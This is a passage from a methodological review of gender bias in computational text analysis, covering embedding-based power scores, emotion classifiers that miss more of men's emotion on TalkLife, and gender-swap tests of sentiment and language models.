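An embedding algorithm needs many examples of a word to place it reliably. Garg and colleagues had human ratings for 300 adjectives but had to drop 70 that were too rare in the historical text. Friedman and colleagues had only 98,000 tweets from Mauritius, compared with 10 million for each of the largest countries. They still found correlations across countries, but a score for Mauritius alone would be much less certain.

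Kozlowski and colleagues propose measuring this uncertainty by resampling. The researcher draws texts at random from the corpus, allowing repeats, until the new corpus is as large as the original. The researcher does this 20 times, trains an embedding on each new corpus, and sorts the 20 scores for a word. The second lowest and second highest scores give a 90 percent confidence interval. A word that appears rarely, or in very different contexts, will have a wide interval.

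The method assumes that the texts are independent, which is doubtful for newspapers that reprint each other's stories. It also can't detect the frequency problem. Every resampled corpus contains roughly the same surplus of "he" over "she", so all 20 scores can be wrong in the same direction and still agree closely.

### Power scores from pretrained embeddings

Researchers can use pretrained embeddings even when they have little text, such as a single article. ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, also give a word a different embedding in each sentence. A person's name might therefore have one embedding where the person gives orders and another where the person obeys them. *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis* (Field and Tsvetkov, 2019) tested whether such embeddings could measure how powerful a text makes someone seem.

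They started with a lexicon of more than 20,000 English words that people had rated for power, among other qualities. For each word, they averaged its embeddings from 42,306 film plot summaries, then trained a regression model to predict the human rating from this average. To score a person, they averaged the embeddings of the person's name in the articles under study and applied the same regression model. They also tried projecting embeddings onto a power direction built from word pairs such as "cowardly" and "courageous".

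On 2,000 held-out words, the regression scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.78 for ELMo and 0.79 for BERT. Field and Tsvetkov also tested a masked version of BERT, in which a placeholder hid the word so that the embedding came only from the surrounding text. The correlation fell to 0.64, so much of BERT's success with the lexicon came from the word itself. "King" may get a high score because kings were powerful in BERT's training text, regardless of what happens to the king in the passage being measured.

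Field and Tsvetkov then scored people in news coverage of #MeToo, the movement in which women publicly accused prominent men of sexual harassment. They reused a test from *Contextual Affective Analysis* (Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov, 2019), in which two annotators read 30 articles that mentioned Aziz Ansari, a comedian whom an anonymous woman had accused of sexual misconduct. After every five articles, they ranked 23 people and organisations from 1 to 7 for power. The researchers discarded rankings on which the annotators differed by more than two points and turned the rest into pairs. For each pair, a method had to pick the one the annotators had ranked as more powerful, so guessing would be right half the time.

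The earlier study used its own method, based on verbs. In "she pushed him away", for example, the verb gives power to "she" and takes it from "him". Existing lists of verbs rated this way covered fewer than 30 percent of the verbs in the articles, so Field and colleagues used ELMo embeddings of the verbs to predict the ratings of the rest. A person's score was the average over all the verbs that had the person as subject or object, and it did not use the embedding of the person's name.

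| Method | Correct, 49 pairs | Correct, 383 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, regression | 36.7% | 44.9% |
| BERT, regression | 42.9% | 41.8% |
| BERT with name hidden, regression | 53.1% | 49.6% |
| ELMo, projection | 42.8% | 43.6% |
| BERT, projection | 49.0% | 49.3% |
| BERT with name hidden, projection | 55.1% | 59.0% |
| Counting mentions | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| Verb-based method | 71.4% | not tested |

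The smaller set contains only people and organisations that appeared with enough verbs from the existing lists. On these 49 pairs, the ELMo regression did worse than guessing, worse than counting how often the articles mentioned each name, and far worse than the verb-based method. The human annotators also found the task difficult, and neither scored above 83.7 percent on these pairs.

### Fame, gender or chance?

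Field and Tsvetkov conclude that the embeddings are biased towards the power relations in their training text. They speculate that ELMo and BERT learned from text that portrayed men like the film producer Harvey Weinstein as powerful, while the #MeToo articles portrayed these men as having lost power. They did not examine how the training text described anyone in the test.

Chance could explain some of the result. ELMo got 18 of 49 pairs right (36.7 percent), with a 95 percent interval of about 25 to 51 percent if the pairs are independent. On the same assumption, BERT's 41.8 percent on the 383 pairs would be hard to attribute to chance. But the pairs are not independent, because they all come from repeated rankings of the same 23 names. A single error, such as rating Ansari too highly, can make a model get many pairs wrong.

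The effect of hiding the name is more informative. On the 49 pairs, it raised BERT's regression score slightly, from 21 correct to 26. But it helped with both methods and on both sets of pairs, whereas hiding the word in the lexicon test made the results much worse. BERT's embeddings of the names therefore probably added something that did not fit these articles. Even with the names hidden, BERT did not produce a good measurement, since three of the four results were still within about five points of guessing.

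It is less clear what the names brought in. Field and Tsvetkov's explanation assumes that #MeToo coverage reversed the usual roles, but the earlier study used the verb-based method on 27,602 articles and found that men remained among the most powerful figures even after accusations, while women dominated the list of the least powerful. If that is right, an embedding that associated men with power would often have matched the coverage.

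The articles about Ansari were unusual because three women journalists had prominent roles. One wrote the original story and two criticised it, and the verb-based method rated all three as more powerful than Ansari or his accuser. If an embedding overrated Ansari, it could have been because he was a man, or because he was a television star and better known than the journalists. Field and Tsvetkov report accuracy only over all pairs, so their results don't separate these explanations.

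When a name had several words, Field and Tsvetkov used only the embedding of the first word, which for most people is the first name. Ansari's score came from "Aziz", as it appeared in the articles, and his accuser's pseudonym was "Grace", which is also an ordinary English word. Some of the scores may therefore reflect associations with a first name and have little to do with the person, which makes it even harder to tell whether they show the stereotypes of the corpus or those of the training data. A clearer test would put famous and unknown names of both genders into the same sentences and compare the scores.

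The experiment does show that a pretrained model can sometimes be useful. The verb-based method also relied on ELMo, but used it to interpret what people did and left out who they were. The method worked well for the #MeToo articles but badly for another task. When Field and Tsvetkov tried to reproduce *Forbes* magazine's ranking of the 20 most powerful people of 2016 from that year's US news, the verb-based scores had a correlation of −0.12 with the ranking, compared with 0.51 for ELMo's regression scores and 0.61 for counts of mentions.

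Reputation helps ELMo's scores match the *Forbes* list, because the list partly ranks reputations, but it undermines a finding about gender from the same data. The list included three women, Theresa May, Janet Yellen and Angela Merkel, and ELMo scored all three below men of similar rank. Field and Tsvetkov interpret this as evidence that the media described the women as less powerful than they were. They also note that other people with the same first names in the training text may have affected the scores.

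This second explanation is at least as plausible. With the names hidden, BERT's scores correlated with the list at only 0.17, which suggests that the sentences around the names contained little usable information about power. The low scores for the three women could therefore come from how "Theresa", "Janet" and "Angela" appear in ELMo's training text, in which case they would not be evidence about the news in 2016.

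### Newer models

Newer language models also bring associations of their own to the texts they process. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, examined the embeddings that Google's Gemma 3 models assign to words before considering context. They scored 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, and found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with survey ratings. These embeddings are a fixed part of the model, so they affect how it processes every text a researcher gives it.

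Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison deeper inside Llama and Qwen models, where correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8. They also found that the directions for different qualities overlap. When they shifted a word's embedding towards "beautiful", for example, the model's ratings of that word on other scales also changed, roughly in proportion to the overlap.

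A similar overlap between power and masculinity would distort a study of how texts portray women. In a hypothetical model, the cosine between the two directions is 0.3 (0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap). If a man's name lies 0.2 further along the masculine direction than a woman's and the names are otherwise alike, the man's power score will be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 higher in otherwise identical sentences. A researcher can measure the actual overlap in any model whose internal embeddings are accessible.

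Newer models encode gender in the embeddings of first names. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, placed 470 first names in the same Wikipedia sentences and projected their embeddings onto a gender direction in four open models. The scores correlated with the share of women among Americans with each name. A name also scored as more feminine near "nurse" and more masculine near "comedian". A name's embedding therefore combines what the model learned in training with information from the passage.

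The associations also affected the models' answers. When An and colleagues asked the models to identify people's occupations from short biographies, the models recognised female-dominated occupations more often if the biography had a woman's name. But the gender scores of the names were only weakly related to the size of this effect, so a researcher can't use such a score alone to predict how biased a model's labels will be.

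A word's embedding sometimes keeps a gender association that the sentence explicitly contradicts. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, so they knew what it had learned from. They gave it short sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber") and projected the occupation word's embedding onto a gender direction. The projection matched the subject's gender far more often when the sentence fitted the stereotype. Occupation words that Dutch speakers use for both women and men tended to stay on the masculine side, even when the subject was a woman.

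This result supports Field and Tsvetkov's general point, because the model carried associations from its training books into new sentences that contradicted them. But the model learned from only about 26 million words, compared with 3.3 billion for the original BERT, and a larger model might adjust better to such sentences. Klein and colleagues also looked only at the occupation word. The word "she" still indicates that the plumber is a woman, and a classifier that uses the whole sentence could use that information.

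Later training does not seem to remove such associations. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed small open models through training and compared their preference for stereotyped sentences with how often the stereotyped words appeared together in the training text. The correlation rose sharply early in pretraining, as the models acquired general language ability, and post-training largely preserved it. Given these five studies, newer models would likely also add outside associations to the measurements in a study like the #MeToo one, but none of the five repeats that test, so we don't know how large the error would be with a current model.

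### Language models trained on one period

Field and Tsvetkov suggest adapting embeddings to a corpus by either fine-tuning a pretrained model on it or training a new model from scratch. Both methods need a large corpus, and fine-tuning starts from a model that already contains associations from other text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a present-day model fine-tuned on historical text could imitate its style well enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the output from real historical writing. The essay concludes that fine-tuning alone is unlikely to remove the risk of importing modern assumptions.

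Researchers have also trained full language models on historical text alone. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a corpus of 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1913. They used only vocabulary from historical documents in the examples that taught the model to follow instructions. This applies the approach of the decade embeddings to a model that can answer questions.

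*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers. When the models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better, though no model was fully persuasive. The benchmark measures general fit with a period, so a good score would not show that a model accurately reproduces the period's gender stereotypes.

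A model trained on everything before 1913 also can't isolate the stereotypes of one newspaper, and a single newspaper doesn't contain enough text to train such a model. Word2vec remains practical for smaller projects. Valentini and colleagues trained it on 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia with a four-core desktop computer, and each pass through the text took about two hours.

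## Do classifiers detect emotion equally well in men's and women's writing?

In the largest direct test, all 18 emotion classifiers made more errors on men's posts than on women's. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, ran the classifiers on 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 users of TalkLife, a social media platform where people share how they feel. The users had stated their gender and tagged each post with a mood, and the researchers treated these tags as the correct labels.

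Before the study, there were good reasons to expect classifiers to make more errors on women's posts, but also good reasons to expect more errors on men's. Machine learning often works less well for women, probably because women appear less often in training data, and the people who label that data may hold stereotypes about how women write. However, earlier research had found that women express emotions more openly, especially positive ones, and that men have more difficulty describing their feelings, so men's posts might give a classifier fewer signs of emotion to detect.

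Smirnov and colleagues preregistered the study by filing their methods and significance thresholds in a public registry before running the analysis. This prevents researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting only the most striking.

### The TalkLife test

The researchers used 16 of TalkLife's 64 mood tags. They grouped the tags into five emotions (sadness, anger, fear, affection and happiness) and the emotions into positive and negative sentiment, which makes 23 classes in all. The preregistered tools were six fine-tuned language models and three dictionary methods, which score a text by looking up its words in a list. The researchers also prompted nine open language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, including the Llama model from the Truth Social study. The 18 tools and 23 classes make 414 combinations.

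The researchers converted every output to positive, negative or neutral and counted two types of error. A valence error is a label of the opposite sign, such as "positive" for a post tagged Lonely. A salience error is a neutral label for a post whose author reported an emotion. Each error rate excludes posts with the other type of error. For example, if a classifier labels a third of negative posts negative, a third positive and a third neutral, both rates are 50 percent, but the total error is 67 percent. An angry post labelled as sad counted as correct because both emotions are negative, so the study doesn't show how well classifiers distinguish them.

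Among the preregistered tools, valence error was significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of tool and sentiment, 43 of 45 combinations of tool and emotion, and 115 of 144 combinations of tool and mood tag. It was never significantly higher for women. The gap also appeared among posts with the same tag, so men choosing moods that are harder to detect can't fully explain it. The gap was larger for salience errors, although some tools have no neutral label and can't make them. The nine prompted models also made both errors more often for men, but Smirnov and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the preregistered plan did not include those models.

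The number of significant results overstates the evidence, because every tool labelled the same posts and each post counts under its tag, its emotion and its sentiment. The significance tests also treated posts as independent, although users wrote nearly 12 each on average. If some prolific men used the tags unusually, all the tools would show more errors for men. With 1.7 million posts, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, so the size of a gap matters more than its significance.

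### The bias attribution factor

To express the size of the gap, suppose that a fraction f of posts by each gender express some emotion. A classifier misses a share e of these posts when women write them and a larger share, e + Δ, when men do. It therefore detects the emotion in f(1 − e) of women's posts and f(1 − e − Δ) of men's. Smirnov and colleagues call the relative difference between these two rates the bias attribution factor:

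bias attribution factor = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

Suppose a classifier misses 20 percent of women's emotional posts (e = 0.20) and 28 percent of men's, a gap of Δ = 0.08. If both genders express the emotion in the same fraction f of their posts, f cancels out of the ratio of detected rates, which is 0.80 / 0.72, or about 1.11. A study would then find the emotion about 11 percent more often in women's posts than in men's.

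The factor was above 10 percent in 48 percent of the combinations of model and mood tag, and the highest was about 50 percent. The table gives the average across models for each tag.

| Emotion | Average bias attribution factor by mood tag |
|---|---|
| Sadness | Lonely 15.5%, Sad 8.6% |
| Anger | Furious 16.6%, Angry 5.3%, Frustrated 4.1%, Annoyed 3.8% |
| Fear | Anxious 12.4%, Nervous 12.1%, Worried 11.7%, Afraid 9.1%, Stressed 8.5% |
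| Affection | Supportive 13.8%, Caring 13.3%, Loving 7.4% |
| Happiness | Excited 23.7%, Happy 9.7% |

The average gap between men and women varies widely, even between labels for the same emotion. Classifiers missed Annoyed posts by men only slightly more often than those by women, but the gap for Furious was about four times as large.

If the emotion classifier in the Truth Social study made similar errors, it would have undercounted men's anger, and the true gap in anger would be wider than the measured one (odds ratio 0.59). The same error would exaggerate women's lead in joy, though probably not create all of it. If 20 percent of men's posts had the joy label, an odds ratio of 1.58 would put women at 28 percent. That is about 42 percent higher, a larger difference than the averages of 10 percent for Happy and 24 percent for Excited.

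These estimates are simplified because the bias attribution factor covers only missed emotion, while a measured rate also includes false positives. Men's positive posts had more valence errors too, and when a classifier has no neutral label, each of those errors adds a post to the negative count. Suppose such a classifier labels 80 percent of women's negative posts and 5 percent of their positive posts as negative, compared with 72 and 8 percent for men. If half of each group's posts are negative, the measured rates are 42.5 percent for women and 40 percent for men, a relative difference of 6 percent instead of the 11 percent implied by missed emotion alone. If only a fifth are negative, the rates are 20 percent for women and 20.8 percent for men, so the classifier slightly overstates how negative men are even though it misses more of their negative posts.

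### When the mix of authors changes

Many studies track the mood of a whole platform over time and don't compare men with women at all. They can still go wrong if the share of posts by women changes. In a population where women write a share w of the posts, the classifier from the first example detects the emotion in

f × (0.72 + 0.08w)

of all posts. Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021), in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, analysed 1.5 billion British tweets and found that men wrote 63.9 percent of those whose author's gender was known, which leaves 36.1 percent for women. Suppose that 20 percent of posts are sad, and that a news story raises women's share from 36.1 to 60 percent without making anyone sadder. Measured sadness would rise from 15.0 to 15.4 percent of posts. A researcher could easily attribute that increase to the news.

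However, the relative increase is only about 2.6 percent. The full 11 percent would require a switch from posts written entirely by men to posts written entirely by women. Smirnov and colleagues compare their factor with earlier findings that anxiety rose 20 percent in Spain after the election of a prime minister, sadness rose 40 percent in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died, and anger rose 80 percent in Germany after the Hanau shootings. A change in who was posting is unlikely to explain increases of that size. Even with a factor of 50 percent, the shift in the example would produce only a 10 percent increase. The risk of error is greater for studies that report small changes or compare communities with very different proportions of women, such as a forum for new mothers and one for football fans.

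Garcia and colleagues avoided the problem by computing the weekly level of each emotion separately for men and women and averaging the two with equal weight. In the example, this gives 15.2 percent both before and after the news story. This is still below the true figure of 20 percent, but the false increase disappears.

Their results also suggest that the distortion can be small in practice. When they compared Twitter with a weekly British survey of about 2,000 people, most correlations for sadness, fear and joy were between about 0.5 and 0.8. A further analysis counted explicit statements of 12 emotions, such as "I am sad", and the correlations were comparable with and without the adjustment for gender. The adjustment would make little difference if the mix of men and women stayed about the same over the two years, so this result is less reassuring for periods when the mix changes quickly.

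### Why do classifiers miss more of men's emotion?

Smirnov and colleagues first suspected the human labels from which most classifiers learn, since readers may have more trouble recognising men's emotions.

To test this, they used enISEAR, a data set that Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) describe in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*. People in Britain and Ireland completed sentences such as "I felt joy when...", producing 143 descriptions for each of seven emotions. Men wrote 423 of the 1,001 descriptions and women wrote 578. Troiano, Padó and Klinger then removed the emotion word and asked five other people to choose which of the seven emotions the writer had felt.

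Readers chose the wrong emotion 27.8 percent of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6 percent for women's. When Smirnov and colleagues took the majority choice for each description, the error rates were 23.4 and 18.2 percent. The first comparison has a much smaller p-value (0.001, against 0.047), but it treats five readings of the same description as independent. The second comparison is fairer, and its result is barely significant at the usual 5 percent level. Men and women wrote about each emotion in similar proportions, so the gap doesn't come from men getting harder emotions to describe.

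Applying the bias attribution factor to these human readers gives 0.764 / 0.722 − 1, or about 6 percent, so hand coding might not remove the problem. The figure isn't directly comparable with the TalkLife results, because readers had to choose among seven emotions and many of their errors were between similar ones. For example, they read 35 percent of the English descriptions of shame as guilt, which would not count as an error on TalkLife.

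Faulty reader labels can't be the whole explanation, because one of the preregistered tools was not trained on them. The classifier in *LEIA* (Aroyehun, Malik and colleagues, 2023) was trained on more than six million posts from Vent, another platform where authors tag their own emotions. It still made significantly more valence errors on men's TalkLife posts, both positive and negative, than on women's.

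An older experiment also weakens the idea that classifiers do worse on men's writing because they see too little of it. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, trained classifiers to predict the ratings British TripAdvisor reviewers gave hotels and restaurants. In one test on three-star hotels, with 4,000 training reviews divided equally between men and women, the predictions correlated with the reviewers' ratings at about 0.78 for women and 0.76 for men. Training only on men's reviews did not close the gap. The difference is small, but it appeared in almost every comparison, and the experiment controlled the gender balance of the training data and used the reviewers' own ratings as labels.

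The remaining explanation is that men put less of their emotion into words. In a companion study of a dictionary method, *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018), Thelwall concluded that men's sentiment is harder to detect because it is less explicit. This explanation fits all the results so far, including human readers' errors. It would also limit what better models can achieve, because a model can't detect an emotion if the text contains no evidence of it.

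But men and women may also use labels differently. Bayerl (2024), in *Gender rating gap in online review*, examined 1.2 billion observations from review platforms and found that women gave more favourable ratings, although laboratory studies in the paper suggested that men's and women's attitudes generally did not differ. If men are more likely to tag a post Furious as a joke, for example, a classifier that correctly labels the joke positive will count as wrong. Someone who tags a TalkLife post Lonely also doesn't need to mention loneliness in the text, so if men rely on the tag more than women do, the gap will be larger than on a platform without tags.

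It is uncertain how well the TalkLife figures apply elsewhere, because the posts are in English, date from 2011 to January 2019, and come from a platform designed for sharing emotions. *Investigating gender and racial-ethnic biases in sentiment analysis of language*, which used interviews with participants in a simulated team competition, found no evidence of predictive bias by gender in common sentiment tools. Predictive bias means scores predict an outcome differently for men and women, so a tool could pass this test and still miss more of men's emotion than women's.

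Smirnov and colleagues also did not test large commercial models, because that would have meant sending users' posts to outside companies. They gave the open models a single short prompt with no definitions or examples. A more capable model might pick up indirect cues in men's posts that these models missed, but the study can't show how much of the gap would remain. The prompt did not mention the author's gender, so the gap does not come from the stereotyped emotions that models assign when told a person's gender.

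### Authors' labels and readers' labels

Smirnov and colleagues argue that people can best describe their own emotions. In a study of loneliness among young men, the natural standard is therefore each man's own label for his text. If he labels it lonely and the classifier does not, the classifier has made an error, even if every human reader would have made the same one.

Readers often disagree with authors about which emotions a text expresses. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 Americans to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people who shared the author's age group, gender and race reached an average F1 of 0.32 against these labels, and people who differed on at least two of the three reached 0.28. Five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored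 higher as a group, at 0.40. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. The study had too few posts to examine men's and women's separately, so it doesn't show whether the models detect emotion equally well in both.

Readers agree with each other about the emotion in a post more than they agree with its writer. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 posts containing text and images, each labeled for emotion by its writer, and had three readers label each of 1,440 posts. The average F1 was 0.57 between readers but 0.47 between a reader and the writer. For joy, it was 0.82 between readers and 0.58 between a reader and the writer. If a model and the human coders used to validate it both miss men's sadness more often than women's, comparing their labels won't reveal the bias.

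Training on authors' labels doesn't fully solve this. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) describes a model trained on the emotion tags Vent users gave their own posts. Its predictions still matched readers' labels better than the users' own tags, probably because the model, like the readers, had only the text.

Authors' labels are also imperfect because nobody can check them against the feeling itself. Li, Zhou and colleagues found many posts that their authors had marked as neutral despite visible signs of emotion. The emotion in a post may also not be the author's. Garcia and colleagues found that tweets containing words for sadness were 75 percent more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person. Bagdon and colleagues therefore distinguish the emotion an author felt from the one the author tried to express and the one readers perceived.

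For some studies, readers' labels are the right standard. The Truth Social researchers wanted to know how politicians present themselves, not what they privately feel. If a senator is furious but posts something that readers find calm, a study of how voters see senators should record the post as calm. Labels that count as errors on TalkLife could be correct in such a study. The TalkLife data contain no reader labels, so they can't show whether the same classifiers match readers' labels equally well for men and women.

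## Does a label change when only the gender of the person described changes?

The TalkLife study compared posts by different people, so men's and women's posts differed in content as well as in author gender. When a study concerns the gender of the person described, researchers can remove those differences with a gender swap test, which changes only the gendered words or names in a text and checks whether the label changes. For most models tested this way, some labels change, but the average effect is usually small and its direction varies with the model and the task.

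### How the test works

The test starts with a sentence such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking." The researcher replaces "mom" with "dad", leaves every other word alone, and gives both versions to the model. Suppose the model scores sadness from 0 to 1 and returns 0.74 for the first version and 0.71 for the second, a difference of 0.03. One pair proves little, so the researcher repeats this for n pairs and averages the differences:

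average gap = (1/n) × Σ (score of female version − score of male version)

If the average gap is further from zero than chance would explain, the model's scores depend on gender.

The formula also works for yes-or-no labels, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Suppose a model labels only the woman as emotional in 8 of 100 pairs and only the man in 3. The label changes in 11 pairs, but the average gap is 5 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancel. A study whose texts described women and men in identical terms would report a false gap of 5 points. The six changes that cancel would not affect that comparison, but they would matter to anyone using the labels of individual texts.

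Editing a text to change a person's gender can introduce errors. For example, "her" has to become "him" in "I gave her the report" but "his" in "her manager". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a program that swaps gendered words automatically, using the neighbouring words to choose the replacement. The program leaves quotations unchanged.

### Sentiment tests from 2018 to 2023

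Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, ran the first large test of this kind. They built 8,640 sentences from 11 templates, seven of which had a slot for an emotion word. Fifty teams were competing to score the emotion in tweets, and the organisers had them run their systems on these sentences too, without telling them why, which produced results for 219 systems.

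Each system scored 1,584 pairs. Most pairs swapped a noun or pronoun, such as "my sister" for "my brother". The rest compared the average score for 20 women's first names with the average for 20 men's. The average gap between the female and male scores was statistically significant for 167 of the 219 systems.

| What the systems scored | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
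| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Positive sentiment | 22 | 9 | 5 |

Among the systems with a significant gap, the average difference was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The net gap was smaller, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the pairs with higher female scores separately from those with higher male scores. For example, the systems that tended to score women as angrier scored the female version an average of 0.019 higher in some pairs and 0.014 lower in others, so their net gap was below 0.02. The largest difference for any single pair was 0.34.

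A system with no significant gap could still be sensitive to gender if its differences in each direction cancelled out. In the anger task, the systems with no significant gap had larger differences than the rest, about 0.04 in each direction. Most of them also performed poorly on real tweets.

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019), in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, trained three sentiment classifiers on the same phrases from film reviews. They then tested them on sentences such as "This woman is a pilot", using 20 professions and 20 pairs of male and female nouns. The two simpler models rated the female versions as more positive, by 0.035 and 0.077. BERT, the most accurate of the three, rated them as less positive, by 0.040.

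About half of BERT's average gap comes from one pair of nouns. Sentences with "spinster" scored 0.404 lower than those with "bachelor", and since each noun pair has equal weight, removing this one would shrink the average gap from −0.040 to −0.021. "Spinster" is an unflattering word and "bachelor" is not, so a sentiment model should probably score them differently. The gap also varied by profession, from −0.132 for flight attendants to a gap in the other direction for pilots, where BERT rated the female versions as more positive. When the researchers replaced the profession with "person", the female versions scored 0.039 higher.

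Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, used real film reviews instead of templates, making an all-female and an all-male version of each review. They scored both versions with 63 classifiers they had built from seven pretrained models in the BERT family. The scores differed significantly for 57 classifiers, of which 41 rated the male versions as more positive and 16 the female versions. But with 25,000 reviews in the test set, even a tiny difference can be significant. The average change in score, ignoring direction, was below 0.02 for every classifier. A change that small alters a positive or negative label only when the score is already close to the cutoff.

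The measured effect also depended on how many words the researchers swapped. For the standard BERT model, the average change was 0.0025 when they swapped only pronouns and 0.0056 when they used a list of 341 word pairs. Removing or balancing gendered words in the training reviews made little difference, which suggests that the effect came mostly from pretraining.

### Imagined emotions

Much larger differences appear when researchers ask a model to imagine how a man or a woman would feel. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) used 7,586 descriptions of events from an international survey in which people recalled times they had felt a particular emotion. The researchers told five models (GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel. Three versions of the prompt produced almost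 213,000 usable answers in total.

| Emotion | Times named as a man | Times named as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

The pattern appeared in all five models, though it was weakest in Mistral 7B. The largest Llama 2 model named anger 3,270 times when answering as a man and 645 times when answering as a woman.

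These differences do not match what people reported in the survey. One woman had felt angry during a serious argument with someone dear to her. For this event, the smallest Llama 2 model answered "anger" when answering as a man and "sadness" when answering as a woman. In another test, the researchers limited the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to the survey's seven emotions. As a man, it named anger for 93 percent of the events that had made people angry, but 51 percent of its "anger" answers were right. As a woman, it named anger for 49 percent of those events, and 81 percent of its "anger" answers were right.

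This is a different task from labelling a text. Many of the descriptions don't state an emotion, so the model has to guess, and the prompts included an instruction to stay true to the characteristics of its assigned identity, which encourages stereotypes. In annotation, the model labels what a text expresses, and the text usually contains some evidence. The nearly twofold difference in anger therefore doesn't estimate the error in a labelled corpus. In the 2018 sentiment test, more systems gave higher anger scores to women than gave higher scores to men. The experiment with assigned identities still suggests a risk for texts that report an event without saying how anyone felt, such as a news story about a minister who left the chamber after a vote.

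### Newer models

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. They first asked each model to imagine the writer of short, childlike sentences about things like dolls and action figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed about 31 percent of the stereotypically feminine sentences to boys but only 1 percent of the masculine ones to girls. Mistral Small 4 showed the opposite pattern, attributing 16 percent of the feminine sentences to boys and 39 percent of the masculine ones to girls. Three models had a significant imbalance in the same direction as Gemini, two had one in the same direction as Mistral, and five had no significant imbalance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two in Mistral's direction, but its imbalance was no longer significant when the researchers left out control sentences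 that stated the writer's gender.

The second experiment was closer to a swap test. The researchers asked models to rate their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.22 for torturing a woman and 5.44 for torturing a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 7 for torturing a woman, torturing a man and abusing a man, but averaged 1.48 for abusing a woman. Three models gave the same answer to every version.

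These effects are large, but each rests on a single sentence. Asking the same question 50 times shows how stable a model's answer is, but not how the model would treat other sentences. The models that always answered 1 or 7 may still have a gender bias that this extreme question could not reveal. Neither experiment involved labelling a text, but they show that the result of a swap test on one model may not hold for another. Claude's answers also show that a gap can appear when one word in the question is changed from "torture" to "abuse".

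Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, used a task much closer to annotation. They took 11,270 posts from AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the poster was at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the poster's and the other person's gender (male or female). GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 32B and a smaller DeepSeek model then judged whether the poster was to blame.

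Changing one person's gender altered from 5.2 percent (Llama) to 19.1 percent (Qwen) of verdicts. Many of these changes were probably random. When Qwen judged the same text five times, 92 to 94 percent of its verdicts matched the most common one, so any two runs disagreed about 9 to 16 percent of the time. But random changes should favour women and men equally often, and 64 to 73 percent of the changes favoured women. The net shift in women's favour, 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points, is therefore a better measure of the gender effect.

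The other person's gender mattered more than the poster's. Making the poster a woman reduced the odds of blame by 9 to 52 percent, while making the other person a woman multiplied the odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, the poster refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the cost. When the poster was a man, all four models excused him if the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him if the partner was a girlfriend.

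In that example, changing one partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex couple. To check whether this explained the result, Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romance. Making the other person a woman still raised the odds of blame in all four models, by factors of about 2.1 to 4.2. The effect of the poster's gender remained significant in three of the models.

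In a dispute between a man and a woman, the two effects add up. A man who posts about a woman gets more blame both because he is a man and because she is a woman. A study that used one of these models to code fault in different-sex couples would therefore exaggerate men's share of the blame and could not separate the two effects.

### Summaries of care records

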